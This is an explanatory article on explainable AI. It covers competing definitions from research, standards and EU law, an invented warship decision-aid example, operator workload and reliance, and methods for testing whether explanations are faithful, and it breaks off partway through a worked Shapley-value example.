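# Explainable AI: what the term means, how testers should define it, and how explanations affect decisions under workload

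## Decision aids, explanations and the operator's workload

Explainable AI (XAI) is an umbrella term for AI whose outputs or workings people can understand. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) credit van Lent and colleagues with coining the term to describe a system that could show its user an easily followed chain of reasoning from the user's order to the system's behaviour. Researchers, standards bodies, lawmakers and defence organisations have since used the term for several different things.

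Much of the interest in explainable AI concerns decision aids, which are systems that recommend or classify while a person makes the final decision. For example, an aid might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor or compare a traveller's face with their passport photograph. The operator is the person who uses the aid to do their job. Keeping an operator in charge makes most sense if they can sometimes tell when the aid is wrong, and explanations are supposed to help them do this. An explanation here means information about why a system gave a particular output or how it produces its outputs.

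Any such aid raises two separate questions: what its developer claims by calling it explainable, and how the explanation affects the decisions of someone who is busy with other things. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers who tried an AI assistant in simulated traffic agreed on average that its output was easy to understand, but most thought the output was unlikely to change their decision. These are questionnaire answers, so they don't establish what the seafarers would do on a real bridge.

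### An invented case

In this invented example, an operator works in a warship's operations room, where the crew combines data from radar and other sensors. A decision aid labels each radar contact "hostile" or "not hostile", and the operator accepts or rejects the label. The operator also has to answer radio messages that keep coming in from other ships and aircraft.

Contact 41 is an aircraft 30 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 240 knots and an altitude of 900 metres. It would reach the ship in about four minutes. It is near a civil air route, and its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, does not reply. The aid labels it "hostile". It may be an attacker, or a small airliner with a broken transponder descending to a coastal airport.

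The aid and its numbers are hypothetical, but the job is real. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher reviewed a series of studies of how US Navy crews judge air threats and proposed guidelines for the threat display of an air-defence decision aid.

### What the aid could show beside the label

Designers have several kinds of explanation to choose from. For contact 41 they might look like this.

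| Kind | What appears on the screen | What it gives the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Starting value 10; low altitude +36; no transponder reply +25; course towards ship +19; near air route −7; total 83 | It shows how far each input pushed the output towards or away from "hostile". |
| Similar past examples | Four recorded contacts with much the same track: three attackers, one airliner | It shows which known cases resemble this one and how they turned out. |
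| Rule | Below 1,500 metres, closing, no transponder reply: hostile | It states conditions that lead to this label. |
| Counterfactual | Had it flown above 1,500 metres, the label would be "not hostile" | It names a change that would have reversed the label. |
| Confidence score | Hostile: 83 per cent | It shows how strongly the model favours this label over the other. |
| Written rationale | "The aircraft is low, heads for the ship and does not identify itself, which fits an attack." | It makes a case for the label in ordinary language. |

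The attribution starts with the model's average output over many contacts, then adds or subtracts a share for each input to reach the output for this contact. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, calculates shares that add up in this way. The shares describe the model, not the actual situation at sea. "+36" means that low altitude raised the model's output, possibly for a bad reason. Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation that Nauta and colleagues found among 312 papers introducing XAI methods, though their collection stops in 2020, before chatbots made written rationales common.

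The categories overlap somewhat. Nauta and colleagues do not give counterfactuals their own category, because a counterfactual answers a different question ("what would have changed the label?") but still has to take the form of a rule, a text or some other kind of explanation. A confidence score may not belong on the list, since it gives no reason for the output. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, mentions explanations and indications of certainty as separate ways to help people judge an AI system's reliability. A score can still be useful. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a schematic aid for submarine surveillance identifies two vessels as civilian but cannot classify a third, so it displays its confidence for "civilian" and for "military" side by side and prompts the officer to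 help. The usefulness of such a score depends on its calibration. If a score of 83 per cent for "hostile" is well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 contacts that receive it will turn out to be hostile. Testers can establish this only by checking the scores against known cases.

The written rationale comes from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. It is the easiest of the six to read but may also be the most likely to mislead. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

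The explanations in the table are what researchers call local, because each concerns a single contact. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for instance which inputs matter most across all contacts. An operator would be more likely to see one in training than on watch.

### Why developers add explanations afterwards

Some older systems could explain their results by printing the steps they had followed. MYCIN, an early medical program, worked through rules that people had written. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes MYCIN's explanations as essentially a trace of that chain of reasoning.

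A learned model has no such chain to print, because nobody writes a rule for "hostile" into it. An algorithm trains the model on recorded contacts whose true identity is known, gradually adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers as closely as they can. A large neural network may have millions of these numbers. Its layers combine the altitude of contact 41 with the other inputs through repeated multiplication and addition, and usually no single number in the calculation represents "flying low". An engineer could print every number and still be unable to say why the model labelled the contact "hostile". This is what people mean by a black box, and the difficulty would remain even if the manufacturer kept nothing secret.

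A person can follow some learned models, such as a short decision tree or a scoring sheet, from input to output, so the model serves as its own explanation. When developers prefer a black box, usually because they expect it to be more accurate, they add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained.

LIME, another attribution method, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many slightly altered copies of contact 41, some higher, some slower, some with a transponder reply, and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, with the copies most like the original counting most, and presents the weights as the explanation. The operator therefore sees a simpler model that approximates the black box for inputs similar to contact 41, and the approximation can be poor. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable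 Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, which describes a US Air Force-funded project to build such tools, calls current explanation techniques generally untrustworthy. It gives no measurements to support this judgement, but the project's developers have little reason to disparage their own field.

### Workload, time pressure and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity and time. Psychologists have never agreed on a definition. In *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 68 definitions before proposing their own, which describes workload as the degree to which a task activates a finite pool of mental resources. Most of the other definitions also include the idea of a limited supply. Several tasks can draw on that supply at once, and the demand changes from moment to moment, so contact 41 places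 more demand on the operator if it appears during a radio call.

Tasks interfere with each other more when they need the same kind of processing, according to Wickens's multiple resource theory, which *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (2026) summarises for control rooms. By that theory, a written rationale should compete with a spoken radio message because both are verbal, even though the operator reads one and hears the other. A bar chart of attributions might compete less with the radio and more with the radar picture.

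An explanation gives the operator more to take in, but it may also save them from looking for the same facts elsewhere. It is unclear which effect is larger. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) cites some studies in which explanations or similar information lowered workload, some in which they raised it, and some in which workload changed little. The studies measured workload in different ways, from questionnaires to performance on a second task, which makes the disagreement harder to interpret.

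A deadline creates time pressure only if it gives people less time than they would otherwise take to decide. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports from earlier experiments that people comparing two faces without a time limit typically answer after five or six seconds. A ten-second limit would therefore put little pressure on most of them, but a two-second limit would, and accuracy fell in one of those experiments when participants had to answer that fast.

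Workload and time pressure are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose an operator is following fifteen contacts, all more than an hour away. Several reports contradict each other, the radio is busy, and the operator has to keep the whole picture in mind. Workload is high, but no contact needs a label urgently. Now suppose the radio is silent and contact 41 is the only one on the screen, but the captain wants an answer in five seconds and the operator would normally take twenty. The operator is under time pressure with very little else to do, although the short deadline itself adds some workload.

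*Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* supports treating time pressure as one of several sources of workload. The experiment, on cockpit touchscreens, varied time pressure and task difficulty separately and asked participants to rate their workload. Each factor raised the overall workload rating. Time pressure had its largest effect on ratings of temporal demand, and difficulty had its largest effect on ratings of mental demand. The experimenters found no sign that either factor changed the effect of the other. Testers who only shorten the deadline therefore learn little about how an operator copes with harder or competing work.

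Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For contact 41, the operator has to notice that an aircraft is low and closing, recognise that this fits either an attack or an approach to the airport, and foresee that it will arrive in about four minutes. Each step can involve uncertainty, and the National Academies distinguish doubt about the data, what the data mean, the forecast, and whether the chosen action will work. A score of 83 per cent concerns what the data mean. If the radar last measured the altitude a minute ago, the score may not reflect that, and the operator would need to see it on the display.

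### Relying on the aid too much or too little

Appropriate reliance is accepting a decision aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, such as when an operator accepts the label "hostile" for an airliner. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, such as when the operator rejects that label for an attacker.

Overreliance on automation and neglect of useful automation are both older than machine learning. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called overreliance "misuse", and the corresponding term for neglect is "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system failed and the crew let it drift off course for a day or more. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their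 benefit.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude, because a person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust it and never examine what it recommends. They also warn against judging reliance by results alone. If an aid labels 20 contacts and gets 16 right, an operator who accepts every label makes 16 right decisions and overrelies four times. A second operator who accepts 14 of the 16 right labels and 2 of the 4 wrong ones also makes 16 right decisions, but overrelies twice and underrelies twice. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second operator has shown any ability to tell good advice from bad.

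Counting such errors requires knowing the true answer. Testers know it in an exercise, but an operator at sea does not, and may learn it too late or never. The counts also treat all mistakes of a kind as equal, although nobody on the ship would. Wrongly accepting "hostile" could bring down an airliner and wrongly accepting "not hostile" could lead to the loss of the ship, but each counts as one case of overreliance.

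## What "explainable" means in research, standards, law and defence guidance

A developer who calls the warship's decision aid explainable could mean that a person can follow the model's calculation from the radar data to the label. The developer could also mean that the screen shows the basis for labelling contact 41 "hostile", or that the operator understands after reading the screen why the aid chose that label. An aid can satisfy one of these claims and fail the others, and published definitions differ mainly in which of them they describe.

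### A model that people can follow

Researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed such papers and concluded that interpretability covers several distinct ideas. One is transparency, meaning an understanding of how a model works, which he divides into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether engineers can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

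A model can have one of these properties without the others. Each branch of a decision tree may state a plain condition, such as "altitude below 1,500 metres", but nobody could keep a tree with thousands of branches in mind. Lipton therefore rejects the common view that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a large enough one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Readable parts can also mislead. In one of his examples, a model's weight for flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

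Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a wrong decision could do serious harm, developers should use models people can follow. An interpretable model, by her definition, is usually "constrained in model form". For example, the developer might limit it in advance to a few inputs, or require its output to rise whenever a certain input rises.

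The same idea appears as an optimisation problem in *Interpretable Machine Learning* by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021). Training looks for the model f with the smallest value of

average of Loss(f, z) over all training cases z + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

and f must also obey any hard limits the developer has set. The loss measures error, the penalty measures how hard the model is to follow, and C sets how much extra error the developer will accept for a simpler model. Suppose the loss is the share of contacts a model mislabels and the penalty is the number of inputs it uses. One model uses 5 inputs and mislabels 12 per cent of contacts, and another uses 40 and mislabels 8 per cent. If C is 0.005, their totals are 0.145 and 0.28, and training prefers the small model. If C is 0.001, the totals are 0.125 and 0.12, and it prefers the large one.

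Someone has to choose C and the penalty, and a sensible penalty depends on the subject. Using few inputs usually makes a model of tabular data easier to follow, but Rudin and colleagues doubt that anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

Rudin objects to explaining a black box afterwards partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, making the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader cannot tell which.

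An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. The model may use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never used race.

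This argument counts against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but it does not rule out narrower statements that are true. For example, an explanation might state that the model would have labelled contact 41 "not hostile" if its altitude had been above 1,500 metres. An engineer can check this by changing the altitude and running the model again. The statement can be true even though it leaves out most of what the model does.

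Researchers disagree about whether models that people can follow are less accurate. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate methods are often the least explainable. The programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), aimed to build explainable systems that kept a high level of performance. Gunning and Aha's graph of this tension is "notional", and Rudin criticises an earlier version for having no data and no units on its axes. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought significant improvements.

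Another of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin found it no more accurate than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes.

Her evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful inputs. For images, sound and text, Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks do better than other methods, but argue that developers can make these networks more interpretable without losing accuracy. An aid that works from altitude, speed, course and transponder replies uses meaningful tabular data, so its developer should at least have tried a simple model before defending a black box.

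### Information about the output

Lipton contrasts transparency with post-hoc explanation, which can be useful without revealing how the model works. People explain themselves in this way. An officer can say why they gave an order even though nobody can trace what happens in the officer's brain. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) responds to critics who doubt that human decisions are interpretable by arguing that people do explain their actions, even though people are neither transparent nor decomposable and sometimes lie.

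On this view, explainability is a property of what a system tells its user. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes explanations as accounts of how or why a given input led to a given output. The National Academies describe explainability as giving information "in a backward-looking manner on the logic, process, factors, or reasoning" behind an action or recommendation. They distinguish it from display transparency, which gives the operator a real-time understanding of the system's actions. The two need different screens: for contact 41, a feature attribution shows how the aid reached its label, while a line reading "waiting for second transponder query; next radar update in 4 seconds" shows what the aid is doing now and what will happen next. The Academies separate the two because of when operators have time for explanations.

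The committee also offers a stricter definition, "the ability to provide satisfactory, accurate, and efficient explanations" of a system's results. By this definition, an explanation can fail because it is wrong, takes too long to absorb, or doesn't satisfy its reader.

Other researchers do not require explanations to be accurate. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, define explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining" and treat truth as a separate property. They point out that science has produced good explanations that were wrong, and that correct information may explain very little. The historical point is fair, since a mistaken theory can still organise what people know, but the definition suits a decision aid badly because the operator wants to know what produced a particular label.

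Even accurate information may leave out what matters. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier, but it doesn't show how the classifier interpreted them. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog that highlight nearly the same areas as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) offers terms for such gaps. An explanation may identify which inputs mattered ("altitude mattered"), or it may state how the model used them ("below 1,500 metres with no transponder reply, the label is hostile"). A deeper explanation includes how the model came to use them that way ("nearly all the low, silent aircraft in the training recordings were attackers"). Someone investigating a mistake would want the last kind, since it suggests where else the aid will go wrong.

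They also distinguish explanations by where they come from. An introspective explanation uses the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation comes from outside that process. Someone reading a post-hoc rationalisation may be unable to tell it from an introspective explanation.

### What the person understands

The remaining definitions depend on someone's understanding. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts an earlier definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and uses "explainability" to mean the same thing. Under this definition, an explanation is one way to help an observer understand a decision, and a simpler model is another.

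Miller distinguishes justification from explanation. A justification argues that a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system reached it. For example, "Low aircraft heading for a warship are dangerous" would justify labelling contact 41 "hostile" even if the model had ignored its altitude.

Operators can also get a true answer to a different question from the one they need answered. Martens and colleagues point out that, for a loan applicant, "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". Similarly, low altitude may be exactly why the aid chose "hostile" without being good evidence that contact 41 is an attacker.

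Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms" to people. This definition treats interpretability as an ability of the system, but only a person can show whether the terms are understandable. They complain that researchers had largely relied on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". In their view, some systems, such as those for postcode sorting, need no explanation, because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that people can trust the results.

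DARPA's definition is the most ambitious. Gunning and Aha describe explainable systems as ones that can "explain their rationale to a human user", characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and "convey an understanding of how they will behave in the future". An explanation would therefore have to help an operator anticipate how the system will handle contacts they have not yet seen. The agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" partly to show its interest in the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha conclude that measuring an explanation's effectiveness requires experiments with users and cannot be done automatically. These experiments cover users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system (how they think it works), their task performance and whether they trust the system appropriately.

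Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, criticise DARPA for naming understanding and trust but leaving out other purposes such as fairness and causality. The DARPA sentence they quote states what the programme would create, so it is easy to criticise as a definition. Their own definition adds an audience, for whom an explainable AI "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". By this definition, the same feature attribution can make a model explainable to the engineer who maintains it but not to the operator on watch.

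Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish explainability from interpretability. Explainability "provides insights to a targeted audience to fulfill a need", and interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what the audience knows about its field. If the aid displays an attribution that the operator cannot relate to anything they know about aircraft, it offers explainability with little interpretability.

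### Standards and terminology

*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) found no consensus among people who write AI standards on what either word means.

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI terminology, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. The definition doesn't require an account of the whole process, and it doesn't specify which humans must understand. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability and interpretability, gives more weight to the audience, describing methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, from end users to policymakers.

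The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out four requirements in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, and the intended recipients should be able to understand them. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output. Under this last principle, an aid trained only on fast jets should perhaps give no label for a slow aircraft like contact 41.

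NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary guidance, defines the terms differently again. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, while interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. A feature attribution for contact 41 would support explainability, while a note that "hostile" means "watch closely" and not "cleared to fire" would support interpretability.

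| Source | Interpretability | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Several ideas, including transparency and post-hoc explanation | No separate definition | Understanding how the model works |
| Miller | How well an observer can understand the cause of a decision | The same | No separate definition |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | How far a model makes sense to an observer | What a model does to clarify its workings | Being understandable without help |
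| Saeed and Omlin | How far the insights make sense to the audience | Giving an audience insights that meet a need | No separate definition |
| Nannini and colleagues | A person's ability to understand the system directly | The ability to communicate how the system works | No separate definition |
| NIST's framework | What the output means for the system's purpose | How the system operates | What happened in the system |
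| National Academies | No separate definition | Information about the basis for an output | How understandable and predictable the system is |

Interpretability is a property of the model in one row and of the person in another. The definition can also change within a single paper. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model, then a few lines later define it as an ability to explain, which is close to what they mean by explainability. A supplier therefore learns very little from a requirement for "an interpretable system" unless the buyer says whose definition applies.

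### What EU law requires

European Union law focuses more on what people can do with an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, organisations that make decisions about people solely by automated means must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Nannini and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and note that the regulation sets no standard for what kind of explanation is sufficient.

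The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use in recruitment. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its recommendations. Neither article requires a model whose workings people can follow, so a provider might comply with a black box if its documentation and display gave overseers what they needed.

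Sovrano and colleagues studied the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained earlier versions of both articles. They found that explainability in the proposal was meant both to help users operate a system correctly and to let providers and authorities check that the system complies with the law. A detailed account of a system's general logic could satisfy an inspector and still be useless to the person overseeing it.

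Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The wording does not necessarily require an explanation of the model's calculation. An employer would have to explain how a candidate's score affected the rejection, but it is less clear whether the employer must show how the model computed the score.

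The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The Act excludes AI systems that are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of these duties would cover the warship's aid if it had no civilian use. A navy that wants an explainable aid therefore has to write its own requirement.

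### The definitions applied to four cases

Four versions of the warship's aid bring out the disagreements.

- **Linear model with 10,000 terms.** The aid takes 10,000 measurements from the radar echo, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. It displays only the label.
- **Persuasive but false rationale.** The aid is a black box, and a separate language model writes that contact 41 is low, closing and silent. The real reason for the label is a quirk of the training data, in which most attackers happened to come from recordings by one type of radar.
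- **Bare confidence score.** A black box displays "Hostile: 83 per cent", and the score is well calibrated.
- **Accurate explanation for engineers.** A black box comes with a correct technical account of what produced the label. A machine-learning engineer can follow the account, but the operator cannot.

| Case | The model | The information | The person's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 10,000 terms | Split: fails Lipton's simulatability, passes his algorithmic transparency | Fails: the operator sees only a label | Fails for the operator |
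| Persuasive but false rationale | Fails: the model is still a black box | Split: can pass for Sovrano and colleagues, fails for the National Academies | Fails for Miller: the operator believes in the wrong cause |
| Bare confidence score | Fails: the model is still a black box | Fails as explainability, but contributes to the National Academies' transparency | Fails: the operator learns no cause |
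| Accurate explanation for engineers | Fails: the account does not make the model itself any simpler | Split: passes the National Academies' broad definition, fails their stricter one for the operator | Split: passes for the engineer, fails for the operator |

Working through the linear model's 10,000 terms by hand would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each, but contact 41 arrives in four minutes. Whether the model is decomposable depends on whether its inputs mean something to an operator. "Altitude" does, but the 6,000th measurement of a radar echo probably does not. Printing all the weights would not help much, since Martens and colleagues count an explanation as irrelevant if it lists every input when most had no effect on the decision. One advantage over a black box is that the model only adds its terms, so an engineer can calculate exactly how much each contributed and show the operator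 the largest few, without the approximation that LIME requires.

The false rationale is the most dangerous case because the operator may still feel well informed. Lipton describes a real system with the same weakness, whose developers trained one model to choose actions and another to produce explanations like those of human players. The explanations could therefore be plausible without matching the reasons for the actions.

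Some researchers would accept this in certain settings. Sheh and Monteath suggest that someone puzzled by a service robot may be better off with an explanation they will accept than with the true one. Miller allows that persuasion could sometimes matter more than giving the true cause, if the aim is to win trust. But an operator deciding whether to accept the label "hostile" needs an explanation that gives them some chance of noticing if the label has a bad basis. Asking operators whether they found the rationale clear would not reveal that it was unfaithful to the model, so testers have to check faithfulness separately.

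The confidence score is close to what DARPA wanted to replace. Gunning and Aha give "This is a cat (p = 0.93)" as an example of output from the systems of their day, whereas their example of an explainable system lists the cat's fur, whiskers and claws. Miller's review of psychological research supports this change, since people find explanations that give causes more satisfying than ones that give probabilities.

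Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish uncertainty, which developers can quantify, from incompleteness, which covers whatever they failed to specify or foresee. A score can express the uncertainty about contact 41, but it can't show the operator that nobody considered airliners with broken transponders when assembling the training data. The National Academies still include a system's confidence among the things operators should be able to see.

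The engineers' explanation shows why it matters to name the audience. It arguably meets the ISO/IEC definition, since engineers are humans. But if it is intended for operators, it fails NIST's requirement that the intended recipients understand it. It could suit an inquiry after an airliner has been shot down. Sheh and Monteath observe that investigators have the strictest requirements for where an explanation comes from and perhaps the most lenient for how easy it is to read, because they are willing to work to understand it.

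### One shared definition or several

Saeed and Omlin argue that researchers need agreed definitions because they use different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts, which makes results hard to share. They also question how anyone can tell whether a new method explains models better than an old one without a satisfactory definition. The complaint is common. They list 23 of the 58 papers in their review under calls for "more formalism", a heading that includes agreed definitions.

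Nannini and colleagues argue that ambiguous policies leave too much to the discretion of whoever supplies the explanations. They warn that this invites ethics-washing, in which an organisation claims to follow ethical principles without putting them into practice.

The argument against a single definition is that it would be wrong for most of the people it was meant to serve. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition can exist, because what makes a model understandable differs between fields. She and her colleagues draw a comparison with accuracy, for which data scientists have dozens of measures and choose whichever suits the problem.

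Martens and colleagues use a rejected loan application to show that people need different explanations of the same decision. A ranking of 100 inputs is of little use to the applicant if an extra $200 of income would have changed the result, but a developer looking for faults may need that detail. Telling the applicant about the $200, which is a counterfactual explanation, can also conflict with the bank's interests because it may reveal an income threshold that the bank wants to keep secret.

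Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesise that the kind of explanation people need also depends on their time and expertise. Someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has only moments to take in an explanation, while a scientist may have days. The hypothesis is meant to be tested by experiment, though it seems likely to be at least partly right.

The disagreement also has roots in philosophy. Sovrano and colleagues compare five theories of explanation. Under causal realism, explaining an event means describing the chain of causes that led to it, whoever is asking. Under the other four, an explanation is fitted to the person, for example by answering their particular question or correcting a mistake in their mental model.

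The two sides are closer than they sound. Saeed and Omlin want agreed definitions, but their own leaves the audience and the need unspecified. A shared definition of that kind would standardise what a developer has to state without prescribing the answers. Lipton asks for much the same when he writes that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition".

Naming an audience resolves the case of the engineers' explanation, which is good for one group and bad for another. It doesn't resolve the case of the false rationale, which could suit operators perfectly and still give the wrong reason for the label. Audiences can reasonably differ over how much detail they want and in what language. Whether the explanation has to be true is a separate decision, and a definition for a decision aid that doesn't require truth will let the false rationale pass.

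## Faithful, understandable and useful explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what produced the output, understandable if its reader can tell from it how the aid behaves, and useful if it leads to better decisions. A faithful explanation can still confuse the operator or make no difference to the decision. Many definitions combine these properties. DARPA's, for example, covers both the system's rationale and the user's understanding of it. The invented cases below show how each property can occur without each of the others.

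| The explanation is | but not | Example for contact 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Understandable | The screen lists every number in the neural network and every calculation that used it. |
| Faithful | Useful | The screen correctly reports that low altitude raised the score most. The operator had already noticed the altitude and decides as before. |
| Understandable | Faithful | The rule "low, closing and silent" lets the operator predict nearly every label, but the model really uses a radar quirk that such contacts happen to share. |
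| Understandable | Useful | The operator can predict the aid's labels perfectly and still cannot tell an attacker from an airliner. |
| Useful | Faithful | The screen highlights "near air route" at random. The operator checks the timetable and finds that an airliner is due. |
| Useful | Understandable | The operator cannot follow the technical account, but has noticed that labels are often wrong when it mentions "channel 7", and checks those contacts again. |

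Each property therefore needs its own test, but researchers have often run none of these tests. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers introducing an XAI method offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and that one in five tested the method with users. Examples cannot establish faithfulness, because an explanation that seems absurd may mean either that the model learned something absurd or that the explanation method misdescribed a sensible model.

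### Deletion tests

A deletion test checks a feature attribution by removing an input and running the model again. If f(x) is the model's output for contact x, the effect of removing input i is

drop(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

In a single-deletion test, removing each input should lower the output in proportion to that input's importance score, and an input that the model ignores should have a score of zero. In an incremental test, the tester removes inputs cumulatively, from most to least important, and records the output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should fall faster than when the tester removes inputs in random order.

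The incremental test also shows whether the explanation is complete. An explanation that includes only one pixel of an image may be correct about that pixel, but removing the pixel will hardly ever change the label.

The main difficulty is deciding what "without" an input means, since every aircraft has an altitude. Setting altitude to zero gives the model an aircraft flying at 240 knots at sea level, and the output may change just because the training data contained nothing like it. Some researchers instead substitute realistic values from other cases. Others retrain the model without the input, but Nauta and colleagues point out that this no longer tests the original model.

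Deleting one input at a time also misses inputs that each have the same effect on their own. Suppose the aid labels a contact "hostile" if it is either low or silent. Contact 41 is both, so removing either input leaves the label unchanged, and neither appears to matter. Removing both together would reveal the problem, but 20 inputs have more than a million possible combinations.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

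A surrogate is a simple model that developers train to copy a black box, such as a short decision tree or LIME's weighted sum. Researchers usually call its agreement with the black box fidelity:

fidelity = number of test cases where g(x) = f(x) ÷ number of test cases

Here f is the black box and g is the surrogate. A decision tree that gives the same label as the aid for 930 of 1,000 contacts has a fidelity of 93 per cent. For numerical scores, testers can report the average difference between the two outputs instead.

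High overall agreement may mean little when one label is rare. If the aid labels only 50 of the 1,000 contacts "hostile", a surrogate that always outputs "not hostile" agrees with the aid on 95 per cent of contacts but explains none of its decisions. Testers can detect this problem by reporting agreement separately for each label.

A more basic weakness is that a surrogate can match the model's outputs for the wrong reasons, as in Rudin's rearrest example. Nauta and colleagues stress that fidelity does not measure correctness, although some papers present it as if it did. They cite a proof that for any classifier, someone could build another that gives the same output on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

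Testers can better judge whether an explanation reflects the model's reasons by applying the explanation method to a model whose workings they already know. They can also build a dataset with only one useful clue, such as artificial flowers that differ only in colour, and see whether the explanation identifies it. A check that takes less work is to replace the model's learned numbers with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned. Passing these checks shows that a method can work, but not that it worked for contact 41.

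### A worked Shapley attribution

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. For example, a simplified aid that uses only speed and altitude might give contact 41 a "hostile" score of 0.2 with no inputs, 0.5 with speed alone, 0.3 with altitude alone and 0.9 with both. The two inputs then share the credit for raising the score by 0.7.

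How much credit speed deserves depends on when it enters the calculation. The Shapley method tries every order and takes the average:

share of input i = average over all orders of (score just after adding i − score just before adding i)

| Order | Speed adds | Altitude adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then altitude | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Altitude, then speed | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
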